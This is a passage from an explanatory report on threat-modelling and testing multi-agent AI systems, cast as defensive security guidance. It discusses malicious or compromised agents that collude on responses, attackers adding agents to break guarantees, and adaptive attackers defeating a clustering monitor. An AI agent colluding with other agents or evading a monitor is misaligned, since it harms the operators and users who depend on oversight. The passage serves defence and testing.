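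The attacker may also be able to change *n*, the number of agents. If two of seven agents are malicious and the attacker adds two more, four of the nine are malicious, and the guarantee no longer applies. A company that tests only fixed teams will miss this. In 42 of the 44 evaluations in the audit, no agent could join during a run, and the other two allowed only limited additions under one administrator.

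*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) has a threat model that suits such tests. Its attacker controls one or more agents, which can agree on their responses. When an LLM combines the agents' answers, the paper considers attackers who know which model it is and attackers who don't. It also includes a worst-case setting, which may overstate what attackers can do in practice, to find a lower bound on the system's security. A design that survives the worst case doesn't rely on attackers failing to discover something, though one that fails may still be adequate against weaker attackers.

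Attackers should be able to adapt, like the people who spent two months trying to beat the clustering monitor. The testers also need to report how many attempts they allowed, since an attack that rarely works may still succeed after enough tries. Small tests can miss such an attack. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, the company would need roughly 300 runs without a failure, for each attacker and each value of *k*.

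Finally, the testers should run the same system on a set of ordinary orders, with and without the defences, and report how many orders fail, how long the rest take, and how often the system interrupts a person. Yang and colleagues advise keeping these results separate from the security results. A combined score such as the one in *TAMAS* makes systems easier to rank, but it can give similar marks to a safe but nearly useless system and a useful but easily attacked one. The manufacturer may reasonably accept different levels of inconvenience for a $50 order and a $50,000 one.

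### When a separate category is useful

Two threats should have separate entries if a control would stop one but not the other, or if different people have to deal with them. Agent impersonation and agent compromise should therefore stay separate, because signatures stop only impersonation. A divided task also needs its own entry, because the control is a total across several accounts, and the person who can set it up may work in finance and know nothing about the agents.

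A threat model can sometimes treat agents the attacker added and agents the attacker took over as the same. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* calls both malicious, which makes sense when the aim is to find out how much harm three such agents can do. The distinction matters when the company is choosing between stricter admission of new agents and better protection of existing ones.

Categories can also be too broad. OWASP's entry on identity and privilege abuse combines two problems that need different controls. Someone who adds signatures and then marks the whole entry as covered would leave the system open to confused-deputy attacks.

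A threat model can also have too many categories. Checking each of the 193 threats against each of the six attackers would mean 1,158 checks, which would take 193 hours at ten minutes each. Much of that work would be repetitive. For example, Nguyen and colleagues list separate entries for an agent that imitates another's appearance on a dashboard, one that falsifies the name on a chat message, and one that falsifies the name on an evaluation result, but a dashboard that displayed only verified names would largely deal with all three. A long list may also seem complete even when it omits the most important path in a particular system, such as a shared spreadsheet of bank details.

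One way to set priorities is by strength of evidence. MITRE ATLAS has graded its techniques this way since September 2025, and its "feasible" grade means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The manufacturer could deal first with attacks that have happened to real companies and with chokepoints that many attacks share. But evidence shouldn't be the only criterion, because some precautions take little work. Nobody seems to have tested what happens when two agents have the same name, yet a developer would probably need only an afternoon to make the roster reject duplicates.
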